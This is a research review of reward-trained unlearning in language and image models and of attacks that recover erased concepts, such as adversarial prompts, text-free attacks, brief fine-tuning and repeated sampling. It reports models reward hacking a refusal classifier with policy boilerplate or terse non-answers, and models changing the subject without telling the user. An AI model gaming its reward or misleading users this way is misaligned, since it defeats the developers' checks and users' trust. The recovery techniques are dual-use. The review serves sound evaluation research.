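Before anyone trained image generators this way, researchers used automatic scores to stop language models from producing toxic text. In *Quark* (2022), Lu, Welleck and colleagues rated a model's outputs with a toxicity scorer and trained the model to write more like the outputs rated least toxic. They used a KL penalty to keep it close to the original model.

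A detector's scores become harder to trust as the training succeeds. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared automatic toxicity scores with human ratings in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. After strong detoxification, some outputs still received high toxicity scores, but people often disagreed with those scores, probably because false alarms make up more of what a scorer flags once most toxic text is gone. The detoxified models also became worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects.

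More recent work uses rewards to remove facts, usually about a famous person. Most of it is tested on RWKU (Real World Knowledge Unlearning), a benchmark with fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions and adversarial prompts about each person. RWKU scores each answer by the share of the reference answer's words that appear in it in the same order. A lower score counts as better forgetting, whether the model has lost the fact, refuses to state it or makes something up.

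### A list of forbidden words

PURGE, a method from Zaradoukas and colleagues, uses a list of 50 terms for each person. The original model answers questions about the person, GPT-4 picks out the names and concepts in those answers, and the researchers check the candidates and keep the 50 most descriptive. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it contains none of these terms and 0 otherwise. A term of several words counts only when all of its words appear, so if "rich man" is on the list, an answer with just "man" still gets the full reward.

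Zaradoukas and colleagues argue that the effect spreads beyond the listed words, because a penalty on the whole answer also discourages the contexts in which those words come up. Their evidence is limited. In the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-Mini, PURGE lowered the average score on the three kinds of RWKU prompt from 0.54 to 0.44. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which directly lowers the probability of unwanted text, lowered it to 0.31, although it used about 22 times as much text. PURGE improved on the original model for eight of nine types of adversarial prompt, but the benchmark compares words, as the reward does, so both can miss a fact stated in different words.

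A pass/fail reward also teaches the model nothing when every answer in a group contains a forbidden term, even if one has a single slip and another has ten. Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried two graded versions. The first is

r = exp(−m / τ)

where m is the number of forbidden terms in the answer and τ controls how fast the reward falls. At the best setting they found, τ = 0.5, one forbidden term leaves a reward of 0.14 and two leave 0.02. The second version weights each term by how central it is to the person, using PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. The reward is 1 minus the weights of the terms that appear, with a minimum of 0. Two central terms with weights of 0.9 bring it down to 0, while two marginal ones with weights of 0.1 leave it at 0.8.

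The weighted reward produced as much forgetting after 500 steps as the pass/fail reward did after 1,500. According to the paper's abstract, both graded rewards consistently beat the pass/fail one, but after 1,500 steps the exponential reward was slightly worse than pass/fail on all three kinds of prompt. Its average score was 0.39, compared with 0.38 for pass/fail and 0.36 for the weighted reward. These gaps are small next to the differences between people. Faster training doesn't make a word list harder to evade by paraphrasing.

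### Rewards for refusing

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, reward the model for refusing questions about the person and for answering similar questions about someone else. To write the second kind, a language model swaps the name in each question, for example replacing Stephen King with J.K. Rowling. The two rewards are

about the person: r = 0.5 × [matches a refusal template] + 0.5 × [names the person]

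about someone else: r = 0.5 × [matches no refusal template] + 0.5 × [resembles the original model's answer]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true of the answer and 0 if it isn't. Zhang and colleagues reward naming the person so that the model is aware of what it should forget. This has an odd side effect: an answer that names King and describes all his novels earns 0.5, the same as a refusal that leaves out his name.

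The questions about other people prevent the model from refusing everything. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with questions about another person the model was meant to forget, its score on related knowledge it should keep fell to 23.6 out of 100, compared with 73.7 with the full method and 87.6 for the original model.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) rewards individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole answers. In the sentence "Stephen King's first published novel is Carrie", only "Carrie" reveals the fact. On questions about the person the model is meant to forget, tokens that state a fact get −1, tokens in a refusal phrase get +1, and all others get 0. On other questions, the signs switch. Fact tokens made up less than 10% of the model's RWKU answers, so a reward for the whole answer would fall mostly on words that have little to do with the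 fact. The method still depends on a list, because a name-recognition program identifies the fact tokens in advance.

Xu and colleagues also train the model to be less certain at the points where a fact would come next. They measure this by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible tokens. The average entropy was 3.96 for invented facts, which the model can't have learned, and 1.42 for real ones. Aiming for the higher figure brings the method closer to imitating a model that never saw the target. However, in answers about Stephen King, unlearning mainly disrupted the first token of each fact and left the predictions for the rest largely unchanged, so a prompt that supplies the start of a name may still bring out the rest of it.

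The table gives average RWKU scores for forgotten people, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Reward | Model | Tested by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list (PURGE) | Phi-3-Mini | Zaradoukas and colleagues | 53.6 | 44.4 |
| Word list (PURGE) | Phi-3-Mini | *Beyond Binary Rewards* | 60.8 | 38.2 |
| Weighted word list | Phi-3-Mini | *Beyond Binary Rewards* | 60.8 | 36.2 |
| Refusal (RULE) | Llama 3 8B | Zhang and colleagues | 76.9 | 27.7 |
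| Refusal (RULE) | Llama 3 8B | Xu and colleagues | 76.9 | 32.5 |
| Token-level | Llama 3 8B | Xu and colleagues | 76.9 | 22.6 |

The same word-list reward lowered the score by 9 points in one paper and 23 in the other, so small differences between methods mean little. NPO ranked well behind RULE in Zhang and colleagues' tests, with a score of 40.3, but slightly ahead of it in Xu and colleagues' tests, with 31.5. The scores also can't distinguish removal from suppression, because a model that has learned to refuse gets a low score even if it still has every fact.

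### Four rewards in 320 runs

Balbastre and colleagues examined what models wrote after training with different rewards. They chose ten famous people for the models to forget, including Confucius, Karl Marx, Bruce Lee and Serena Williams. For each person, they trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes (0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) with four rewards and two starting points, for a total of 320 runs across all ten people.

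With a cold start, GRPO began from the original model. With a warm start, it began from a model fine-tuned on answers that move to a neighbouring topic. For instance, the model should talk about martial arts in general when asked about Bruce Lee's martial art.

The reward F is 1 if the answer contains no term from PURGE's list for that person, and 0 otherwise. The reward N is the probability that the answer is not a refusal, as estimated by a classifier from garak, an open-source tool for testing language models.

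- Word-list reward: r = F
- Anti-refusal reward: r = 0.4F + 0.6 × F × N
- Refusal reward: r = 1 − N

The fourth, the rubric reward, gives 0 to any answer that the classifier labels as a refusal. For the other answers, GPT-5.4-nano answers five yes/no questions, and the first line that applies sets the reward.

| Verdict on the answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Leaks information specific to the person | 0 |
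| Centres on the person | 0.1 |
| Evasive filler with some useful content | 0.2 |
| Evasive filler with no useful content | 0 |
| Not useful | 0.4 |
| Useful, but unrelated to the question's broader topic | 0.6 |
| Useful on the broader topic, with no leak | 1 |

Suppose a user asks which book made Stephen King famous. The answers below would earn these rewards if the classifier and the judge made no mistakes and only the first answer contained a listed term.

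| Answer | Word list | Anti-refusal | Rubric | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names *Carrie* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Describes the plot of *Carrie* without any names | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Discusses horror fiction in general | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The word-list reward gives the last three answers the same score. The anti-refusal reward lowers the score for refusing but still gives the disguised leak the maximum score.

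### What the models learned to write

A different language model, GPT-5.6-luna, labelled the finished models' answers to 60 questions per person not used in training. An answer could get several labels. One label, semantic leakage, means that the answer reveals information specific to the person, in any wording. Almost all of the original models' answers did this. The table shows the median results over the ten people after warm-start training.

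| Reward | Model size | Useful on the broader topic | Semantic leakage | Refusal or avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.5B | 6% | 3% | 98% |
| Word list | 1.5B | 2% | 1% | 99% |
| Word list | 3B | 60% | 33% | 73% |
| Word list | 7B | 96% | 50% | 18% |
| Anti-refusal | 0.5B | 91% | 58% | 20% |
| Anti-refusal | 1.5B | 98% | 31% | 38% |
| Anti-refusal | 3B | 95% | 45% | 33% |
| Anti-refusal | 7B | 98% | 37% | 46% |
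| Rubric | 0.5B | 98% | 1% | 71% |
| Rubric | 1.5B | 99% | 3% | 61% |
| Rubric | 3B | 98% | 2% | 83% |
| Rubric | 7B | 98% | 2% | 78% |
| Refusal | 0.5B | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Refusal | 1.5B | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Refusal | 3B | 7% | 0% | 100% |
| Refusal | 7B | 9% | 7% | 95% |

With the word-list reward, the 0.5B models avoided 98% of the questions, while the 7B models answered most of them and leaked in half of their answers. Differences in the models' behaviour before GRPO may explain much of this. Since the reward doesn't favour refusals over disguised leaks, training mostly amplifies whichever passing answers are already common. After the warm start but before GRPO, refusal or avoidance made up 40% of answers at 0.5B, 10% at 1.5B, 8% at 3B and 0% at 7B.

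Some of the leaks in the 7B models were not evasion. The auditor found the person's name or an alias in 35% of the answers. A word list should catch most of those, so training had probably not finished suppressing the name within its 150-step limit. The difference between 35% and the overall leak rate of 50% is a rough estimate of how often the models leaked without naming the person. For the anti-refusal reward at 3B, the corresponding figures are 22% and 45%. These estimates are rough because each figure is a median over ten people and the lists contain more than names.

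Results also varied widely between people. Under the word-list reward, the middle half of the 7B leakage rates ranged from 14% to 62%. Balbastre and colleagues trained each combination only once, so it's unclear how much of this spread is due to the person rather than chance. They also took their word lists from PURGE, which had built them from another model's answers. Lists based on Qwen's own answers might have caught more.

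The rubric reward clearly did best at combining useful answers with little leakage, but the comparison favours it. The warm-start training taught exactly the kind of answer the rubric rewards and continued until more than 10% of sampled answers earned the rubric's full reward. Balbastre and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show the rubric would do best from a neutral starting point.

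### Similar benchmark scores, different behaviour

RWKU scores hide most of these differences. At 3B, the score fell under all four rewards.

| Reward (3B, warm start) | Change in RWKU score | Useful on the broader topic | Semantic leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | −0.316 | 60% | 33% |
| Refusal | −0.261 | 7% | 0% |
| Rubric | −0.218 | 98% | 2% |
| Anti-refusal | −0.217 | 95% | 45% |

By this measure, the models trained with the word-list reward scored best on forgetting, although they leaked in a third of their answers. Models trained with the rubric and anti-refusal rewards scored almost the same as each other, but one group leaked in 2% of answers and the other in 45%.

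The benchmark can also show little forgetting in a model that refuses or avoids every question in the audit. With the refusal reward at 1.5B, the auditor labelled 100% of answers as refusal or avoidance, yet the RWKU score fell by only 0.024. The rubric reward lowered the score by 0.163 at the same size, so it had room to fall further. The models had probably learned a fairly shallow form of suppression, in which they refused questions phrased like those in training but still supplied the facts when the benchmark questions were phrased differently.

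At every model size, GRPO with the rubric reward lowered scores on the general trivia questions in the benchmark's tests of general ability, compared with the warm start alone. The 7B model's score fell from 0.43 to 0.33. Models that learn to avoid stating facts about one person may start to avoid stating other facts as well.

### Fooling the refusal classifier

Balbastre and colleagues print two answers that exploit the garak classifier in opposite directions. The first comes from a 1.5B model trained from a cold start with the anti-refusal reward. Asked how the Industrial Revolution influenced Karl Marx, the model apologised and wrote that "I am programmed to adhere to the laws and guidelines" of its creators. It followed with two more paragraphs about ethics, sensitive topics and its wish to help, and never answered the question. The classifier labelled this a non-refusal. A short "I don't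 know" would have received a reward of about 0.4, but policy boilerplate that avoids the listed terms and is classified as a non-refusal receives close to 1.

The second answer comes from a 7B model with a warm start and the refusal reward. The model was asked how Marlon Brando's method acting had influenced film, and its whole answer was "This method is transformative." The classifier scored this as a refusal, although the model neither declined to answer nor said it didn't know. Both answers are examples of reward hacking.

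The paper doesn't report how often either exploit occurred. In the cold-start 1.5B runs with the anti-refusal reward, the median rate of refusal or avoidance was 100%, so the reward failed to prevent avoidance there. But some of those answers could be ordinary refusals that earned 0.4. Running the garak classifier on the audited answers would show how many it wrongly passed.

### Useful answers that avoid the question

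The auditor labelled 61% to 83% of the rubric-trained models' answers as refusal or avoidance, and also found about 98% of them useful on the broader topic. Both labels can apply to the same answer because "refusal" in the audit includes avoiding the topic. One 7B model, asked which martial art Bruce Lee created, wrote about Taekwondo, aerobics and kung fu films. The researchers wanted this kind of answer, and their instructions for writing the warm-start examples say to move away from the specific question, which an auditor can reasonably call avoidance.

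Plain refusals probably account for little of the 61% to 83%, because they would rarely be useful on the broader topic and the rubric gives them no reward when the classifier recognises them. Separate labels for refusing and changing the subject would show whether this is right.

A developer may still not want this behaviour. In the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models, only 1% to 3% of answers directly helped with the question. The Bruce Lee answer changes the subject without notice to the user, so an open refusal might be more helpful. The answer also received the full reward despite some doubtful film history, such as citing *The Last Samurai* as an example of karate in the cinema. The rubric covers whether an answer is concrete and coherent, but not whether it is true.

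### Answers the model never samples

GRPO can reinforce an answer only if the model sometimes produces it. Balbastre and colleagues call this condition policy support, and their cold-start runs often lacked it. With the rubric reward, five of the ten runs learned at 0.5B, two at 1.5B, one at 3B and none at 7B. All the warm-start runs learned.

A run counted as having "learned" if, during its first pass through the prompts, more than 5% of the groups contained answers with different rewards. This is a weak criterion, since the one cold-start 3B run that met it still leaked in 98% of its answers.

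If a share p of the model's answers earns a reward and the rest earn nothing, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one rewarded answer is

1 − (1 − p)⁸

At p = 10%, the level at which the warm-start training stopped, 57% of groups contain such an answer. At p = 0.1%, fewer than 1% do. Larger groups raise these shares, but pilot runs with the word-list reward at 3B and 7B failed even with 32 answers per question. If the same 5% rule stopped those runs, and p was similar for every question, then fewer than one answer in 600 avoided all the listed terms. That is plausible, since a capable model asked about Bruce Lee will nearly always use his name.

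Two studies that reward refusals found that training worked much less well without a first step that makes the model more likely to refuse. Zhang and colleagues used a warm start, in which the model learns to refuse from examples. With it, the RWKU score fell from 76.9 to 27.7, and without it, only to 71.4. Replacing the warm start with an instruction to forget the person lowered the score to 44.2. Guang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASRU*, trained models that answer questions about images. They first shifted the model's internal representations towards those it has for people it has never seen. Without this step, GRPO lowered the overlap with the correct answers from 0.60 to 0.55, compared with 0.40 for the full method. The starting rate of refusals doesn't need to be high. In a smaller model, the first step raised it to only about 5% of sampled answers, and the model then learned to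 refuse from those through GRPO.

Zaradoukas and colleagues found that PURGE left more of the target knowledge in larger Qwen models, and they suggest this is because larger models memorise more. Larger models may also produce fewer answers without forbidden terms, which would leave GRPO with less to reinforce.

### How far to trust the audit

Balbastre and colleagues tested one model family and always took the model's most likely answer. A leakage rate of 2% under those conditions doesn't rule out leaks under repeated sampling or after further training.

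The leakage rates also depend on the auditor, GPT-5.6-luna. It did not supply the training reward, but it comes from the same developer as the rubric judge, GPT-5.4-nano, and both may miss some of the same leaks. The paper reports no comparison between its labels and human ones.

Guang and colleagues did compare judges, by having three language models score the same answers from 0 to 5 for how well they avoided leaking the target. Their method averaged 3.04 from GPT-4o-mini, 4.60 from GPT-5.1 and 1.98 from Claude 4.5, while people gave it 4.37. All three models still ranked it above the five alternatives. If auditors of text answers disagree to a similar extent, the large gap between the rubric reward and the anti-refusal reward would probably remain under a different auditor, but the rubric's leakage rate could be well above 1% to 3%.

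## Does the concept come back when someone tries to recover it?

Researchers have recovered the erased concept from most of the models they have attacked, sometimes by fine-tuning on a few unrelated photographs. Two reward-trained image models resisted adversarial prompts well, but the main experiments in their papers don't test whether further training restores the concept, as it did with several other erasure methods.

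### What each test supplies

Every recovery test gives the model some help, and the kind of help determines what the result means. If the test adds only randomness or unrelated data, a concept that returns must already have been in the weights. If the test includes pictures of the target, the model may have copied the concept from them or learned it during the test.

| Test | What it supplies | If the concept returns | If it doesn't |
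|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling or added noise | More chances | The model could already produce it | It is rare or absent under these settings |
| Adversarial prompts or embeddings | An input found by a search | The model still responds to some input, though a learned embedding may carry part of the concept | This search failed |
| Part of a picture | Visual information about the target | The model can continue the picture, perhaps by copying | The model can't finish it or steers away from it |
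| Training on unrelated data | Changed weights | The concept was still in the weights | This training didn't release it |
| Training on the target | The concept itself | Little, without a control | This training failed to teach it |

An adversarial prompt is an input that a search program has picked because it makes an erased model produce the target. It may look harmless or meaningless to a reader. Quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory, belongs in the same row as training on unrelated data.

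### Searches, noise and unfinished pictures

Lu and colleagues ran several of these tests on the same erased models, none of which was trained with a detector reward. The tests covered ten objects and three art styles. ESD, the standard prediction-pushing method, has an x version that changes only the layers that take in the prompt and a u version that changes the wider network. UCE edits the prompt layers with a formula, and RECE repeats such edits to block inputs that bring the concept back. The task vector method trains a model to draw the concept more often, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. STEREO searches for adversarial inputs and uses them to erase the concept again.

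The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, in percent.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned embedding | Adversarial prompt | Added noise | Unfinished picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 21.2 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 6.1 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 36.9 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 45.4 |
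| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 54.8 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 62.1 |

All seven methods appear to succeed on ordinary prompts. RECE also does well against adversarial prompts, which bring the concept back in 7.2% of its images, but a learned embedding brings it back in 58.2%. A developer who ran only the adversarial-prompt test would rank RECE above ESD-u, even though ESD-u does better on the learned-embedding and unfinished-picture tests.

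The added-noise test is the easiest to interpret because the noise contains no information about the target. Lu and colleagues added random noise after each denoising step so that the model could depart further from its usual path. They tried seven noise levels and kept the image that CLIP rated closest to the concept. Keeping the best of several runs raises the rate at which the concept appears, but it can't produce a church from a model that has no information about what a church looks like.

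Some of the concepts came back when the sampler added a moderate amount of noise. With two standard samplers that do this, the classifier detected the concept in 13% to 21% of images from ESD-u, ESD-x and UCE, compared with close to 0% with the usual sampler, which adds no noise. An erasure rate measured with a noise-free sampler can therefore overstate how well the same model suppresses the concept under a different setting.

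For the unfinished pictures, the original model carried out the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model did the rest. By then the picture may already contain the outline of a church, which a model could perhaps complete without knowing much about churches. The model erased with gradient ascent produced the concept only 3.2% of the time from such starts, so the outline alone isn't enough for every model. But gradient ascent also damaged unrelated concepts, so that model may have failed partly because it had become worse at generating images in general.

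Another test shows how easily information supplied by the tester can be mistaken for recovery. Lu and colleagues masked part of a picture of the target and used each erased model to fill the gap. The classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the results for every method, including gradient ascent, but it was applied to the whole picture, including the unmasked part supplied by the tester. Within the masked area, CLIP similarity to the concept ranged from 22.7 for STEREO to 26.9 for UCE, compared with 29.5 for the original model.

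Attacks that use no text can succeed where every text attack fails. In *VisualErase*, six attacks based on prompts or embeddings never recovered Taylor Swift's face from a STEREO model, according to the celebrity detector. The text-free attack TINA+ recovered it in 94% of cases. For Van Gogh's style, the best text attack on STEREO succeeded in 4% of cases and TINA+ in 46%.

The paper's ablation suggests why. When the researchers trained only the predictions the model makes with a prompt, TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style in 66% of cases. When they also trained the predictions it makes without one, the rate fell to 0%. An edit can change how a model responds to the words "Van Gogh" while leaving its ability to paint in that style largely intact.

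### What further training brings back

Liu and Zhang report some of the highest recovery rates, but these are weaker evidence of stored knowledge than they first appear. They erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and fine-tuned the resulting models in two ways. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the object, averaged over the ten objects.

| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
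|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Reversed ESD took about 200 training steps and DreamBooth 500. In a timing test on one consumer graphics card, both methods restored the erased concept "cassette player" in under seven minutes.

Reversed ESD uses no pictures of the target. It trains the erased model's noise prediction towards

ε(related concept) + γ × [ε(concept) − ε(no prompt)]

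where γ sets the strength. For a church, the related concept is a building. The interpretation depends on which network makes the predictions in this formula. Liu and Zhang describe the attack as using signals within the erased model. But ESD trains a model so that the difference in brackets points away from the concept, and amplifying it should make churches even rarer. The paper also uses one symbol for the network in the formula and another for the erased model. If the predictions came from the original model, as seems likely, the attack copied the concept back from a network that still had it. A model that had never drawn a church might then have learned to draw one in the same way.

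DreamBooth trains directly on pictures of the target, so it adds information about it. After DreamBooth, images from the ESD models scored an average of 0.67 on CLIP similarity to descriptions of five painters' styles, about three times the original model's 0.22. The original model can't have stored a stronger version of the style than it ever showed, so the training pictures probably supplied much of the style.

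A weak result after DreamBooth training is also hard to interpret. The UCE model still drew recognisable golf balls in 68.5% of images after erasure, but in only 15.0% after DreamBooth training on golf balls. That drop reflects the training recipe, since the model could already draw golf balls before that training.

*Erased but Recoverable* avoids most of these problems by fine-tuning on data unrelated to the target. The researchers erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then trained each erased model for 200 steps on four photographs of a dog. They used three common fine-tuning methods: DreamBooth, LoRA (which trains a small set of added weights) and Custom Diffusion (which changes only selected parts of the model). The table gives the success rate of adversarial prompts before and after fine-tuning.

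| Erasure method | Before | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 76% | 91% | 87% | 76% |
| UCE | 86% | 89% | 90% | 89% |
| Co-Erasing | 12% | 77% | 77% | 54% |
| ResAlign | 38% | 38% | 40% | 40% |
| SHACE | 14% | 26% | 26% | 32% |

Fine-tuning could do little further damage to the ESD model's erasure, because adversarial prompts already succeeded three times out of four. Co-Erasing, which learns from images as well as text, is more worrying. It looked better than any other method in the table before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on the dog photographs removed most of its advantage. The success rate of ordinary prompts also rose from 2% to 30% after DreamBooth.

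ResAlign and SHACE, both designed with later fine-tuning in mind, changed much less. SHACE, the paper's own method, leaves alone the parts of the network that fine-tuning tends to preserve, on the theory that an edit stored there is easily undone. In a test on guns, SHACE and a version without this protection both scored 0% on ordinary prompts before fine-tuning. Afterwards, SHACE scored 6% and the unprotected version scored 34%.

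Fine-tuning on four pictures of a dog can't teach a model to draw nudity, but the scores could still exaggerate how much nudity returned. The researchers counted an image as nude if NudeNet found bare feet, armpits or a belly in it. If an erased model had largely stopped drawing people, and fine-tuning made it draw them again, some with bare feet, the score would rise without any nudity. This can't be the whole explanation, because a different classifier judged the gun images, and the success rate of adversarial gun prompts on Co-Erasing still rose from 10% to 48% after DreamBooth.

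### How reward-trained image models hold up

*FlowErase-RL* compares its reward-trained version of FLUX with two fine-tuning methods, ESD and EraseAnything, and with DVE, which steers generation without training. The table gives the paper's "attack success rate" for nudity. P4D is another source of adversarial prompts.

| Prompts | ESD | EraseAnything | DVE | *FlowErase-RL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
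| I2P (ordinary) | 69.6% | 59.8% | 33.4% | 8.8% |
| MMA | 30.5% | 24.7% | 37.0% | 2.5% |
| Ring-A-Bell, three sets | 41–61% | 7–26% | 25–29% | 9–15% |
| P4D | 37.4% | 20.5% | 11.7% | 9.7% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 71.3% | 87.1% | 32.8% | 4.9% |
| Reported average | 50.8% | 30.8% | 28.0% | 8.7% |

The reported average for EraseAnything appears to be a mistake, since its seven rates average 35.1%. The correction doesn't affect the ranking.

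The paper's appendix defines the rate behind the 8.7% average using the share of images flagged before and after erasure. But the I2P figure matches a ratio of detected body parts, 53 after erasure to 602 before, or 8.8%. One image with four detected parts counts four times, and an attack that already failed on the original model adds nothing to either total. The average is fair for comparing methods on the same prompts, but it isn't the share of attacks that worked and isn't comparable with the 91% in *Erased but Recoverable*.

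Han and Li report even stronger results for ForceForget. NudeNet flagged none of the images from 285 Ring-A-Bell prompts or 1,000 MMA prompts, and 1 of 272 from P4D. DuMo, which doesn't use reinforcement learning, came close on Ring-A-Bell (1 of 285 flagged) and P4D (6 of 272), but not on MMA (36 of 1,000).

Another test used image-to-image generation, in which the user supplies a starting picture as well as a prompt. Each model received 800 nude images and the prompt "a photo of a naked person". The setting that controls how much the model changes the picture was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. NudeNet found no nudity in 96.4% of ForceForget's outputs, compared with 8.4% to 28.6% for five other methods. NudeNet probably missed few nudes here, because it flagged more than 90% of the outputs from the worst-performing method.

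For the other methods, this result doesn't prove that the model retains the concept of nudity. A model that had never seen a nude might keep much of the starting picture because it was told to change only part of it. For the same reason, it is hard to explain ForceForget's high score by a missing concept. The model seems to have learned to cover up or replace nudity when prompted for it, which is useful to a developer but is closer to avoiding the concept than to losing it.

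The clothed starting pictures may be more informative, because any nudity in the output had to come from the model. When Han and Li supplied a picture without nudity and the same prompt, NudeNet detected nudity in none of ForceForget's outputs, but in about 40% of outputs from both RECE and SafeGen, another fine-tuning method.

All these tests use prompts, and ForceForget edits how the model reads prompts. It changes only the key and value weights in the cross-attention layers, which carry information from the text to the image. *VisualErase* tested a version of its own method restricted to those weights, and TINA+ still recovered Van Gogh's style in 46% of cases. ForceForget could have the same weakness, and an attack without text would test this.

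Neither *FlowErase-RL* nor Han and Li report fine-tuning their erased models on other data in their main experiments, and *Erased but Recoverable* doesn't include a reward-trained model. Good results against prompts don't predict whether a concept will stay erased after fine-tuning, as Co-Erasing shows. Fine-tuning might bring the concept back, because an adapter or a KL penalty keeps the change to the model small, and a small change may be easy to reverse. Repeating the test with four dog photographs and 200 training steps would take little data or compute.

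### Asking a language model many times

Most unlearning tests for language models take the single most likely answer to each question, a procedure called greedy decoding. Deployed chatbots usually sample, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure how much this matters. For each question they draw k answers, score each for how much of the forgotten information it contains, and keep the highest score:

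leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

Here S₁ to S_k are the scores, each between 0 and 1, and E is the average over random draws. If the score is simply 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, and each answer leaks independently with probability p, the formula becomes

leak@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a fact appears in 2% of answers (p = 2%) and a user generates 50 answers (k = 50), the chance that the fact appears at least once is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%.

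In practice p is unknown. The tester draws n answers, more than k, and counts the number c that leak. Reisizadeh and colleagues then calculate the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain at least one leak:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 4 of 200 answers leak, this gives 69% for k = 50. Putting 4/200 = 2% into the simpler formula gives 64%, which is too low on average because the curve flattens as p grows.

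The same average leakage across questions can come from very different situations. If every question has a 2% chance of leaking on each attempt, 50 attempts per question will extract about 64% of the facts, but if 2% of the questions always leak and the rest never do, 50 attempts will extract no more than one attempt would. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the whole curve as k increases, including how fast it rises. The 2% leakage that Balbastre and colleagues found under greedy decoding can't be used as p in the formula, because it is the share of questions that leaked and doesn't measure the chance of a leak on a second attempt.

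Reisizadeh and colleagues tested unlearned models on TOFU, MUSE's news articles and WMDP. For almost all existing methods, leakage rose sharply with k, the number of sampled responses. They traced this to the first revealing token. Greedy decoding never picks it, but sampling sometimes does, and the model then completes the fact with high confidence. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that unlearning Stephen King mainly disrupted the start of each fact.

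GRPO also trains on sampled answers, so it should do better than methods that train on fixed text. But a leak that occurs once in 1,000 answers will rarely appear during training, while a user who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing it.

Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method is also called RULE but is different from the refusal reward of Zhang and colleagues. In each round, it samples several answers from the current model, picks the ones that leak most and adds them to the text to be forgotten. On TOFU, leakage stayed near zero even with 128 answers per question. The method uses an evaluation metric to choose which answers to add, so if the same metric also produces the final score, the model has been evaluated on a metric used to train it.

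### Stored knowledge or a new lesson?

An example in Reisizadeh and colleagues' paper shows why repeated sampling needs a control. The models were asked which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, and the correct answer is 669. Three unlearned models produced irrelevant text under greedy decoding, but each produced 669 within 64 samples. The model retrained without the forgotten articles also produced 669 within 64 samples, so the example can't show that the unlearned models retained the answer from the article. A number close to 666 is an obvious guess, and 64 samples allow many guesses.

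The control is to run the same attack on a model that never learned the target and compare the success rates. Suppose a model that had never seen a church drew one in 40% of images after Liu and Zhang's DreamBooth training. ESD models averaged 47% after that training, so only 7 percentage points would be evidence of stored knowledge. If the control model drew a church in only 5% of images, 42 points would be.

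Nobody has retrained Stable Diffusion without images of churches, so the next best option is to choose recovery training data from which the model can't learn the target. Deeb and Roger trained on one set of forgotten facts and tested on another. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used text from outside the forgotten subject.

Researchers attacked a 7-billion-parameter language model after each of three kinds of training meant to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology. RMU scrambles the model's internal representations of the subject, NPO is negative preference optimization, and DPO (direct preference optimization) was used to teach the model to refuse. Before this training, the model answered 64.4% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

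| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Adversarial prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Edited activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 10 unrelated examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The ten examples came from material the model was supposed to keep, such as general biology. They raised RMU's score by 31.7 points, or about 400 more correct answers out of 1,273. Ten examples can't contain 400 answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully.

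Łucki and colleagues also tried to read the answers from the model's intermediate layers. That worked worst on RMU, at 31.8%, and best on the refusal-trained model, at 48.2%. Yet RMU was the easiest to reverse with further training, losing almost all its protection after ten unrelated examples, more than the refusal-trained model lost. On this evidence, unlearning was no harder to undo than refusal training.

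Earlier work had reported that adversarial prompts failed against RMU, but when Łucki and colleagues adapted the attack to the way RMU works, accuracy rose from 29.9% to 53.9%. In the image experiments, Han and Li used published lists of prompts, and *FlowErase-RL* seems to have run the same prompts on its model before and after erasure. Neither searched for prompts that work against the reward-trained model itself, so a tailored attack might do considerably better.

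### Errors in scoring a recovery

Researchers usually use a detector to judge whether a recovery attempt has worked, and its false alarms add up over repeated attempts. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time. If a model answers each question 64 times, the chance of at least one false alarm per question is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or 47%. A model with no knowledge of the subject would then appear to leak on nearly half the questions. A detector's mistakes tend to cluster on particular questions, which makes the share of questions affected smaller but harder to predict.

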